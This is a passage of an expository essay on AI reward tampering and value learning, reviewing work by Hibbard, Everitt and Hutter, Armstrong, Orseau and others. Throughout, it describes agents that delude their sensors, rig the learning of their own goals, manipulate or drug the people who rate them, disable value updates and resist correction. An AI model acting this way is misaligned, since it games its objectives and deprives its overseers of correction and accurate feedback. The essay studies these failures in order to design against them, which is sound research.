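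During training, the agent can infer that a third variable exists, because two true-or-false variables have only four combinations and can't produce a cycle of seven. If it switches the box on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never been interrupted, so the count must continue in a part of the world the agent doesn't observe. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidates for the simplest possible rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. A chance run of reversals could still mislead the agent, but this becomes very unlikely as training gets longer.

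After training, an agent that keeps the box off can guess perfectly. The hidden $r$ always equals the previous $s$, which the agent has just seen. If the box was on at the previous step, the agent has to predict that $s$ from older observations, and it is right 99% of the time. (In his 2015 book, Hibbard gives 0.99 as the accuracy of the agent that keeps looking, but by his equations this is the accuracy after one blind step.)

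The agent loses more expected utility the longer it is blind, because a reversal it misses also changes later values. In every seven unseen steps, there are four at which a reversal would flip the value the agent has to guess, and two such reversals would cancel out. After $m$ of these steps, it guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.98^m)$. This is about 0.96 after seven blind steps and 0.72 after seventy, and it approaches 0.5 if the box stays on. Every use of the box lowers the agent's expected utility, so the agent leaves it off.

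In the second world, the agent can see the variable its goal refers to. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, while two hidden variables keep count. The agent scores 1 if its guess at one step equals $s$ at the next. If it keeps looking, it can predict $s$ whenever the value carries over, which is three steps in four, and has to toss a coin on the fourth:

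$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If the box is always on, the agent never sees the new values, so its guesses are right half the time and its utility is 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 applies when the agent sees the current value before guessing the next. In Hibbard's framework, the agent acts first and observes afterward, so it must predict two steps ahead. Two predictions in every four then span a change, which lowers the average to 0.75. The agent that observes still does better than the one that is always deluded.

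However, the comparison rules out only permanent use of the box. Once the agent has seen a new value, it knows the next three, so it could switch the box on for three steps and look again at the next change without losing anything.

Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate learned model can predict everything without looking, so it places no value on further observation. Without the 1% reversals, the agent in the first world could leave the box on forever and still guess perfectly. In the 2015 book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. This randomness gives an agent a reason to keep checking, but only as often as something relevant to its goal changes unpredictably.

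### An agent that gains nothing by looking

Hibbard says he demonstrates the approach by examples and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. But he also gives a general reason why such agents won't delude themselves. To maximize utility, they need to make the probabilities in the second formula more precise, which requires them to keep observing their environment.

The reason holds in his examples because both agents score by guessing correctly. It doesn't hold for every goal, because sharper probabilities increase expected utility only if the agent can use them to make better choices. Suppose the robot's suction motor is broken, and its goal is just for the floor to be clean, which has a probability of 0.1. If it looks through its camera, which is right 95% of the time, it has a 14% chance of seeing a clean floor, which would raise the probability to about 0.679. It has an 86%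 chance of seeing a dirty one, which would lower it to about 0.006. Its expected utility is

$$0.14 \times 0.679 + 0.86 \times 0.006 \approx 0.1$$

If it glues the photograph over the lens, its expected utility is also 0.1. The two are equal because an agent's later estimates, averaged over everything it might see, always equal its present estimate. The same would be true in Hibbard's first world if the agent's goal were for $r$ to be 1, since it can't affect $r$.

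The broken robot is therefore indifferent to self-delusion. This makes it much better than the reward maximizer, because the robot has no incentive to abandon a task for a better picture. But it also has no incentive to remove a photograph that accidentally gets stuck to its lens.

A working motor would give the robot a reason to keep its lens uncovered. If a single patch of dirt is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and the robot has time to clean only one, it succeeds half the time with a covered lens and every time if it can see where the dirt is. Most jobs people would give a robot are like this, so most model-based goals would give it some reason to keep its sensors accurate. The strength of that reason depends on how much the robot can do about what it sees.

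Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result for an agent that takes a single action. They split each state of the world into an inner state $\check{s}$ and the delusion, if any, that affects the agent's input. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s})$$

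where $B$ is the agent's belief about what the action leads to. The delusion doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one. The theorem describes the indifferent robot better than it describes Hibbard's guessers, who lose by deluding themselves. According to Everitt and Hutter, Hibbard told them that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, though they thought a similar argument applied to both.

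The theorem's condition excludes some goals that look safe. The number in the robot's reward memory is part of the state of the world, so a utility function that scores states can value a 1 in that memory. A robot with this utility function and a perfect model of its own wiring will deliberately bridge the contacts. Everitt and Hutter construct such a utility function to show that scoring states doesn't guarantee protection from wireheading.

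### Finding the goal in the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. In Hibbard's approach, they write a description instead, and the agent looks for the part of its model that matches. In the first toy world, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches only $r$. It would be ambiguous if that world had two unobserved variables. In a real case, the description might refer to a man called John Smith and his health, and the designers could add his address, photographs or recordings of his voice. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to look for a match.

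Hibbard assumes that the matching algorithms are available and points to research on recognizing people and objects. The approach therefore requires some prior knowledge of the world. In chess, designers know the whole environment and can write the model themselves, while in the physical world they know enough to describe what they care about. If they knew nothing, they couldn't write a model-based goal, but he argues that other kinds of agent would have the same difficulty. A reward signal that accurately specifies what an agent should do already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world.

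Matching a description to the wrong variable in the model could be worse than finding no match. "The floor is clear" might match either the model's variable for dirt or its variable for what the camera shows, and the two nearly always agree while the camera works. A robot whose goal was matched to the camera variable would have an incentive to glue a photograph of a clear floor over the lens. In the second toy world, the agent can distinguish $s$ from its observation of $s$ because it has switched the box on, changed what it saw, and found the old value still there after switching the box off. An agent that had never used the box would lack this evidence, so training may have to include some of the tampering that designers worry about.

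In a short 2013 note, Hibbard agrees that the approach needs an accurate model, but says that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard is right that inaccurate models are dangerous, whatever the agent's goal is. But a model could predict every observation correctly and still have no single part that corresponds to John Smith's health, or have several.

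Everitt and Hutter make a related objection. They find Hibbard's argument against wireheading convincing, but point out that someone has to define the utility function over the agent's own representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network, its state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and the designers may not be able to tell which numbers represent the position on a chessboard. A reinforcement learner avoids this difficulty because its reward comes from outside, so nobody has to interpret its internal states.

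### Asking simulated people

Hibbard had already proposed a way to use a model without understanding how it works internally. Several researchers had suggested giving powerful machines human values so that the machines would not take actions people dislike, such as seizing their resources. But people are bad at writing down their values. Hibbard describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two faces from photographs, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred that one. Hibbard compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules, and concludes that machines should learn human values statistically too.

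A machine has to be powerful to learn human values, but it isn't safe to run until it has learned them, so Hibbard divides the work between two agents. The first only calculates $\lambda(h)$ and reports the model, and takes no actions of its own. Its data come from many separate assistants, each of which talks to one person and so never learns a model of society. The history is complete before the calculation starts, so a false report can't improve the score. Hibbard proves that this agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else, though the proof assumes that the agent consists only of the calculation.

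The second agent acts in the world and uses the model to judge possible futures. For each future, it asks the simulated version of every person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The simulation is random, so the agent averages over the answers each person might give, then averages those results across people. A final adjustment gives more weight to raising low ratings than to raising high ones, so that the agent prioritizes helping the least satisfied people.

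The designers no longer have to find happiness or health among the model's variables, because they can ask the model questions in ordinary language. Hibbard says that people don't know how to explain human behavior by examining such a model. However, the method relies on simulations good enough to converse in each real person's place, and he admits that nobody could calculate his equations exactly with the resources of this universe.

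*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard wrote that his paper had since been largely forgotten. He also considered it a weakness that he hadn't referred to research on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from how they behave.

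### Agents that change the people they ask

Simulated ratings reintroduced a flaw in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, in which a machine would modify people to be easier to satisfy. He calls this corrupting the reward generator. Suppose the robot's owner would rate a clean flat at 0.8 but, if the robot drugged her, would rate even a filthy flat at 1. A robot that relies on the future owner's simulated rating therefore prefers to drug her.

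To avoid this, Hibbard has the agent evaluate possible futures using people's present values. The agent runs two copies of its model, one set in the present and one in a possible future, and lets the simulated present owner explore that future through an interactive display. If she rates the drugged future at 0.05, the robot will clean the flat instead. The robot gains nothing by changing her values later, because the calculation uses only her present ones.

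In the 2015 book, Hibbard writes this as a utility function of three histories, $u(h_m, h_x, h')$. The agent learns its model from $h_m$ and uses people's values at the end of $h_x$ to judge the possible future $h'$. To use present values, it sets $h_x$ equal to $h_m$.

The list of people also has to stay fixed while the agent plans, or the agent could gain by creating new people who are easily pleased. Anyone who dies in a possible future gets a rating of 0, because if the agent dropped the dead from the average, it could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die.

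### An agent at odds with its own definition

Human values change, and Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving our old ones. He asked whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. The agent's model also improves with experience, and its utility function should improve with it. Hibbard therefore has the designers build in regular updates to both.

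The updates are part of the agent's program, and the agent doesn't choose them for their expected utility. It judges any change to its goals by its current utility function, as in Hibbard's 2012 proof about self-rewriting agents, so it has an incentive to disable the updates.

Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and treats Armstrong's "motivated value selection" as one case of it. Another case is an agent that has to maximize utility within constraints, and so has a reason to remove them. In MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he says the problem arises whenever designers give a utility maximizer special actions that don't maximize its utility.

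His answer was the self-modeling agent, which Hibbard introduced in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* and revised in the book. Instead of searching through possible futures with its present utility function, this agent learns from its own past how valuable its actions turn out to be. In the 2015 version, it works in four steps:

1. For each past action, it calculates the discounted utility of everything that has happened since, using the values people held just before the action.
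2. It checks whether people later came to rate those same events more highly. If they did, the action may have worked by changing them, and the agent records its value as 0.
3. It finds the most probable program that predicts these recorded values from its actions and observations.
4. It takes the action for which that program predicts the highest value.

The utility function was changing throughout the recorded history, so the agent learns the whole changing procedure instead of the latest version of the function. It therefore has no fixed function to protect from updates. It can also learn how useful extra computing power is. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's strength from how many moves ahead it can search.

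The check in the second step is crude. Its strictest form gives an action no credit if people come to rate the events that follow it more highly at any later time, whatever changed their minds. If the robot taught its owner to enjoy chess, or if she came to like it on her own, every earlier action could lose its credit, just as drugging her would. Hibbard offers two looser versions, one based on the average change in ratings and the other on their trend, but neither identifies what caused the change.

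Hibbard told MIRI that the self-modeling agent was a formal counterpart of DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learned to play video games from the screen and the score. Both learn from experience to predict an action's value. This makes the new agent more like the learners Welch had in mind in 2011, which would favor a broken value calculator if it produced high numbers. In the mathematical model, each recorded value is correct by definition, but in a real machine it would be the output of a circuit that the agent might be able to reach.

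Hibbard addresses part of this problem by excluding direct changes to the program from the agent's set of actions. He acknowledges that no simple filter could exclude indirect methods, such as building another machine to alter the program, so the agent must have no motive to use them. He has no proof that the agent would lack such a motive, so he recommends estimating and minimizing the probability that it will depart from its designers' intentions.

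## When the agent can influence the evidence about its values

A value learner's actions shape the history it treats as evidence about its goal. Dewey argued in a footnote that the agent still can't purposely make any utility function more probable. This holds for some value learners, but it doesn't follow from the axioms of probability alone.

The argument relies on the same fact that made Hibbard's broken robot indifferent to a photograph over its lens, which is that a rational agent's later estimates average out to its present one. For a utility function $U$, a history $h$ and a next action $a$, this means

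$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha)\,P(U \mid h') = P(U \mid ha) = P(U \mid h)$$

The left side is the average weight that $U$ will end up with if the agent takes action $a$. The first equality holds if the agent's predictions and its weights on utility functions come from a single joint distribution. The second holds if the agent's choice of action carries no information about which utility function is right. In Dewey's framework, designers can write the weighting rule $P(U \mid h')$ separately from the agent's predictions, and the axioms then require only that the weights add up to 1 after each history.

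An agent that can influence the evidence about its values can choose its goal instead of learning it. Suppose the cleaning robot has eight plastic objects on its floor and ten steps left, and can ask either the owner or her son, each four steps away. Its rule gives all the weight to whatever the first person it asks tells it. It already knows that the owner would say "clear it" and the son would say "leave it". If it asks the owner, it has time to remove six objects and scores 6. If it asks the son, it leaves all eight and scores 8, so it asks the son. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't prevent this, because they do so in both cases.

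A rule derived from one joint distribution would prevent this. If what the owner says determines the right goal, a robot that knows what she would say already knows its goal, and talking to her son does not change that goal.

### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015) named this kind of steering in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. His example is an agent that gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask which value is correct, and it knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided, so it causes three deaths and scores $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. It therefore chooses not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

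This is odd behavior for a rational agent, because I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. But *The Value of Knowledge* points out that Good's theorem assumes an experiment doesn't affect the state of the world in any relevant way. Armstrong's agent breaks a similar assumption, because asking the question changes the utility function it will use to score the result.

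Armstrong first proposed that no action should change the expected weight of any utility function, a requirement he called conservation of expected ethics. He then showed that this isn't enough. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two values, each of which counts a different thing. It can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it makes any. If it doesn't ask which value is right, it makes three of the easier thing and expects to score 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the right value is the one that is harder to satisfy, so it will make only one and score 1. It therefore avoids asking. By symmetry, each value has an expected weight of 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, so the agent satisfies the requirement and still refuses to learn.

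The requirement therefore has to hold given any fact $f$ about the world:

$$E\left[P(U \mid f, a)\right] = P(U \mid f)$$

Motivated value selection can arise whenever an agent can break this equation by predictably shifting its values when some fact is true. An agent that satisfies the equation, and judges each future by the weights it will have there, learns about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful.

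He could, however, describe an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it receives a signal to switch from utility function $u$ to $v$, its utility becomes

$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. Suppose the robot expects to score 8 if it goes on clearing the floor, and 3 if it switches to watering plants. After the switch it expects $3 - 3 + 8 = 8$, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal or by provoking it. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good, so the agent can calculate what would happen without a switch. Armstrong proved that such an agent purely maximizes $u$ before the switch and purely maximizes $v$ afterward.

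The drawback is that before the switch, the agent plans as if the signal will never get through. Even if the robot knows it will be watering the plants tomorrow, it will throw them out today to remove one more speck of dirt. It also has no reason to protect the device that delivers the signal, and could dismantle it for parts. Armstrong regarded making an agent converge on good values as a much bigger problem.

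All of this assumes the agent can calculate its expectations exactly. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an approximate value learner whose task is to flag every 9 in a collection of handwritten digits. A neural network scores each decision between −1 and 1, and is retrained at each step on the labels people have supplied so far. An agent that makes the decision with the highest current score avoids wireheading but doesn't plan. An agent that plans ahead using the network it expects to have later can gain by influencing the people who supply the labels. The essay proposes testing designs by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains, and the agent that plans ahead might press it.

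Short-sighted planners also have a reason to rewrite their later selves. The essay adds that a planner that cannot do this, such as a Go program, may play a weaker move now to limit its later self's options. To stop the agent from manipulating its labels, the essay suggests having it predict them with a model that leaves out the effects of its own actions. The model would be wrong, but the agent would no longer predict any benefit from manipulating the labels. Later researchers formalized a similar idea.

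### Learning values from a reward that can be faked

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, a concrete form of value learning in which the agent learns its utility function from a reward signal. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$. A person who has the true utility function observes $s$ and sends a reward equal to the utility of $s$. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, it may receive a different reward $r$.

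The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts which states and rewards it will observe, and $C$ gives each candidate utility function a weight. When the agent receives $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that doesn't assign exactly $r$ to $s$. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

This agent seems to use reward only as evidence, since what it scores is the state. But the innermost sum covers only the utility functions that survived, and each of them assigns $r$ to $s$. The average of numbers that all equal $r$ is $r$, so the formula reduces to

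$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, r$$

This is exactly the value function of an ordinary reward maximizer, so the agent wireheads for the same reason.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can either keep the game level or lose it. A level game is worth 0 under both $u_1$, which has a weight of 2/3, and $u_2$, which has a weight of 1/3. A loss is worth −1 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$. The program can also fix its sensor so that it always reads 1. If it loses with the sensor fixed, it receives a reward of 1 in a lost position, which only $u_2$ can explain. The program then becomes certain that losing was the goal, so it gives this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for keeping the game level.

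Their remedy is to restrict the agent to actions for which its two sets of beliefs agree. For every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to, it must be true that

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

$C(r \mid s)$ is the total weight of the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$. In the lost position, $C$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1. Because the two probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to take that action.

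The proof that this removes the incentive is short. In any state $s$, only one reward, $u(s)$, leaves $u$ in the running, and receiving it divides the weight of $u$ by $C(u(s) \mid s)$. Any other reward reduces that weight to 0. On average, then, the weight of $u$ after the reward arrives is

$$B(u(s) \mid s) \times \frac{C(u)}{C(u(s) \mid s)} = C(u)$$

The two probabilities cancel because they are equal for every permitted action. The value of a permitted action is therefore $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which doesn't include the reward. For the chess program, losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the program keeps the game level. The agent can still learn, since only the average of its later weights is fixed. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look provides no information, but seeing the milk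 does.

Designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading, because the agent can compare its two sets of beliefs itself. But this comparison can miss some tampering. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ had equal weights, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probabilities in the lost position unchanged, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The agent would gain nothing from the swap, so Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that agents tamper with their sensors only deliberately. Another risk is that the pool of utility functions may include one that values the observed reward itself. No evidence can rule out this function, because it fits every reward the agent could receive.

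In their experiment, an agent could move to any of 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or 3. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent inferred the weights of the utility functions accurately, and in most versions of the experiment its permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor. The agents knew exactly what each action would do and acted only once, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it under harder conditions.

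The method requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor works properly, but Everitt and Hutter left open how designers could ensure this. They suggested taking a few states in which the designers know the sensor works and solving linear equations for the weights in $C$. Two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment, but Everitt and Hutter did not know how much error the method tolerates, or what happens if no set of weights fits. Designers could instead start from $C$ and derive $B$, but they would need to specify how each state distorts the reward. If they could do that, they could simply have the agent maximize the undistorted reward.

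### When no agent can find the true reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked how much any agent could learn from a reward that might be false. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the truth from the start.

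They first proved that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. Suppose standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's sensor and gives it the maximum reward, while baking cakes gives it less. The robot can't tell from its observations that the shower reward is false, because for every world that fits them, there is a mirror-image world that fits them equally well, in which each true reward $x$ is replaced by $1 - x$. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

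Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, they constructed sets of worlds in which both a reward maximizer and an agent that uses reward only as evidence of the true reward do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each agent's worst-case long-run regret is 0.99 per step. Using reward as evidence is not enough to protect a value learner.

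The agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a high reward observed in a corrupt state. For example, a robot might observe a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom, and know that at most one of the rooms is corrupt. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the robot could instead learn about both rooms from either one, and in each room it observed 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom, those rewards would have to be correct, because any other pair would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

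Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, the majority is right. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the agent that uses reward as evidence falls to zero in the long run. Stories about human life could supply such data, since people can tell them almost anywhere and about almost any situation. So could careful human evaluations in a laboratory. Watching people act is less reliable, because their actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

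These theorems don't cover the delusion box, because they assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that each state's corruption never changes. An agent inside a delusion box could break both assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues list this case among their open questions.

For agents without the extra data, they recommend a quantilizer, which chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. They tested it on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9 each. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged at most 0.03 in true reward. A quantilizer with a threshold of 0.2 averaged 0.38 with one goal tile, 0.59 with two and 0.74 with four, roughly as expected from a random choice among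 the goal tiles and the corrupt one. The results varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there. With a threshold of 0.8 and one goal tile, the average was only 0.05.

### Learning processes that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, returned to agents that can choose whom to ask. Orseau, who had helped to invent the delusion box, was among the authors. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ determines the right reward function $R$, and the agent's history serves only to identify the environment:

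$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

They also define a weaker property, unriggability, which holds when the agent's behavior can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable one. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the goals because losing is much easier than winning.

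Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behavior. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also lead the chess program to lose on purpose, because the reward functions tied to each environment can be strange mixtures of winning and losing. The stronger property prevents an agent from steering what it learns, but designers still have to connect environments to sensible goals.

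A riggable process has worse consequences. Suppose a child knows that her mother will tell her to become a banker, for a reward of 10, and her father will tell her to become a doctor, for a reward of 1. Asking her mother reduces her reward by 1, whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because that gives her 9 rather than 1, even though asking her father would have been better according to both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss after some relabeling of its reward functions.

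The researchers tested a version of the example with Q-learning on a grid of 12 squares. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives each career equal weight until it visits a parent, then adopts that first parent's answer. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by following a fixed default plan of going to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct and ran each agent 1,000 times.

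| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently at random | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same random answer from both | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

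In the first case, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because only the visit changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids a question for the same reason. Without an answer, it still gives the banker's reward a weight of one half, so it values the money at 4.9.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. An agent told to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on gains nothing by writing in it. The method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but designers have to choose a good default plan, and the agent has to predict what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running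 will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance.

### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; revised 2021) used causal diagrams to compare many of these proposals. The diagrams show the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything in between, with arrows to show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, so the diagrams can show that a design is free of a particular motive but can't show that it has one.

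In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that change how much it earns for rocks and for diamonds. Five designs lead to different behavior:

| How the agent scores its plans | What it does |
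|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Uses the tiles to make both valuable, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, foreseeing how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring how a change would affect its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
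| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes straight to the user to find out, then gathers diamonds |
| By the reward function the user would have set under a fixed safe plan | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The second and third designs are the realistic and ignorant agents from the 2016 work on self-modification. The ignorant agent's indifference looked like a defect in that work because the agent might change its goal by accident. In this setting, the same indifference lets the user correct a mistake that the realistic agent would protect. The choice between the two depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes or their own errors.

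Everitt and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind each result. The designs that use the current reward function work only if that function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, a weakness the Simpleton Gambit also exploits.

The design that estimates the user's intentions needs a model of how the user's feedback relates to those intentions. The designers have to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the model from data. A common choice is to assume that users act more or less rationally, but this assumption doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual design avoids this problem, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe plan.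 Both designs also leave the agent with a reason to learn faster, which it could do by interrogating the user by force.

In their diagrams, Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as a separate problem, in which the agent tampers with the reward function's input instead of the function itself. One solution they consider is Hibbard's, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs. They point out that it depends on how the agent encodes those beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would now encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresaw this when planning would have a reason to prevent its model from changing, even when the change would improve its predictions, while an agent that ignored the effects of such changes would not have that reason.

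Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers can combine these methods so that an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering, as long as the assumptions hold. The designers still have to specify a good reward function, or a good way to learn one.

### General utility functions for AIXI

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to goals other than reward. They argue that a reward-driven AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose, so agents whose goals users can specify are worth studying. They proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to a history's utility.

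Their framework covers the utility functions that Hibbard and Orseau had proposed for agents like AIXI. It should also cover Dewey's value learner if the learner's weighted sum, which is itself a utility function over histories, is continuous. But the theorem also applies to learning rules that an agent can rig. For example, the robot that knows what the owner and her son would each say has an optimal policy, which is to ask the son.

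## What the papers took from machine learning, and what it took from them

All the agents in these papers plan with a model of their world. The working reinforcement learners of 2011 handled only small tasks, and few of them planned this way. According to Richard Loosemore's essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, programs at the field's 2008 competition drove an underpowered car up a steep hill, played Tetris, hovered a simulated helicopter and kept a ball away from opponents in simulated soccer. The programs acted through moves such as accelerating the car or turning a block, which could not change the code that kept the score.

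### Learners that people could run

The program closest to the theory was an approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published early in 2011. It replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of trees that predict the next bit of input from the last few bits. It samples possible futures at random and looks further into the promising ones, instead of working through them all. Without being given the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

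A small-scale version of the planner Ring and Orseau described therefore already existed when they wrote. But a prediction tree can predict only patterns that have already appeared in its input. A cleaning robot that used one would be closer to a Q-learner than to AIXI, in that it would have to bridge its contacts a few times by chance before it could plan to do so again.

Model-free learning made a large advance in December 2013, when the London company DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image. A version published in *Nature* in February 2015 played 49. DQN keeps the idea behind Q-learning's update but replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which takes in the latest screens and outputs an estimate for each joystick move. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) called DQN possibly the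 most sophisticated general-purpose AI to date. He noted that the network represented screens similarly when it predicted similar future scores from them, even if they looked different.

DQN's reward comes from changes in the game score, and its joystick moves normally can't write directly to the memory that holds the score. But *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by the researchers who drew the causal diagrams of tampering, describes a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use the bug to redefine the score. According to the post, such tampering was beyond the agents of the time in most environments.

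### The bad rewards that practitioners knew

Practitioners had been running into badly chosen rewards for years. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for heading toward the goal and not penalized for heading away. Ring and Orseau describe a similar case, a robot that turns in circles, but give no source for it.

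A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a cure. The designer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds a bonus to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

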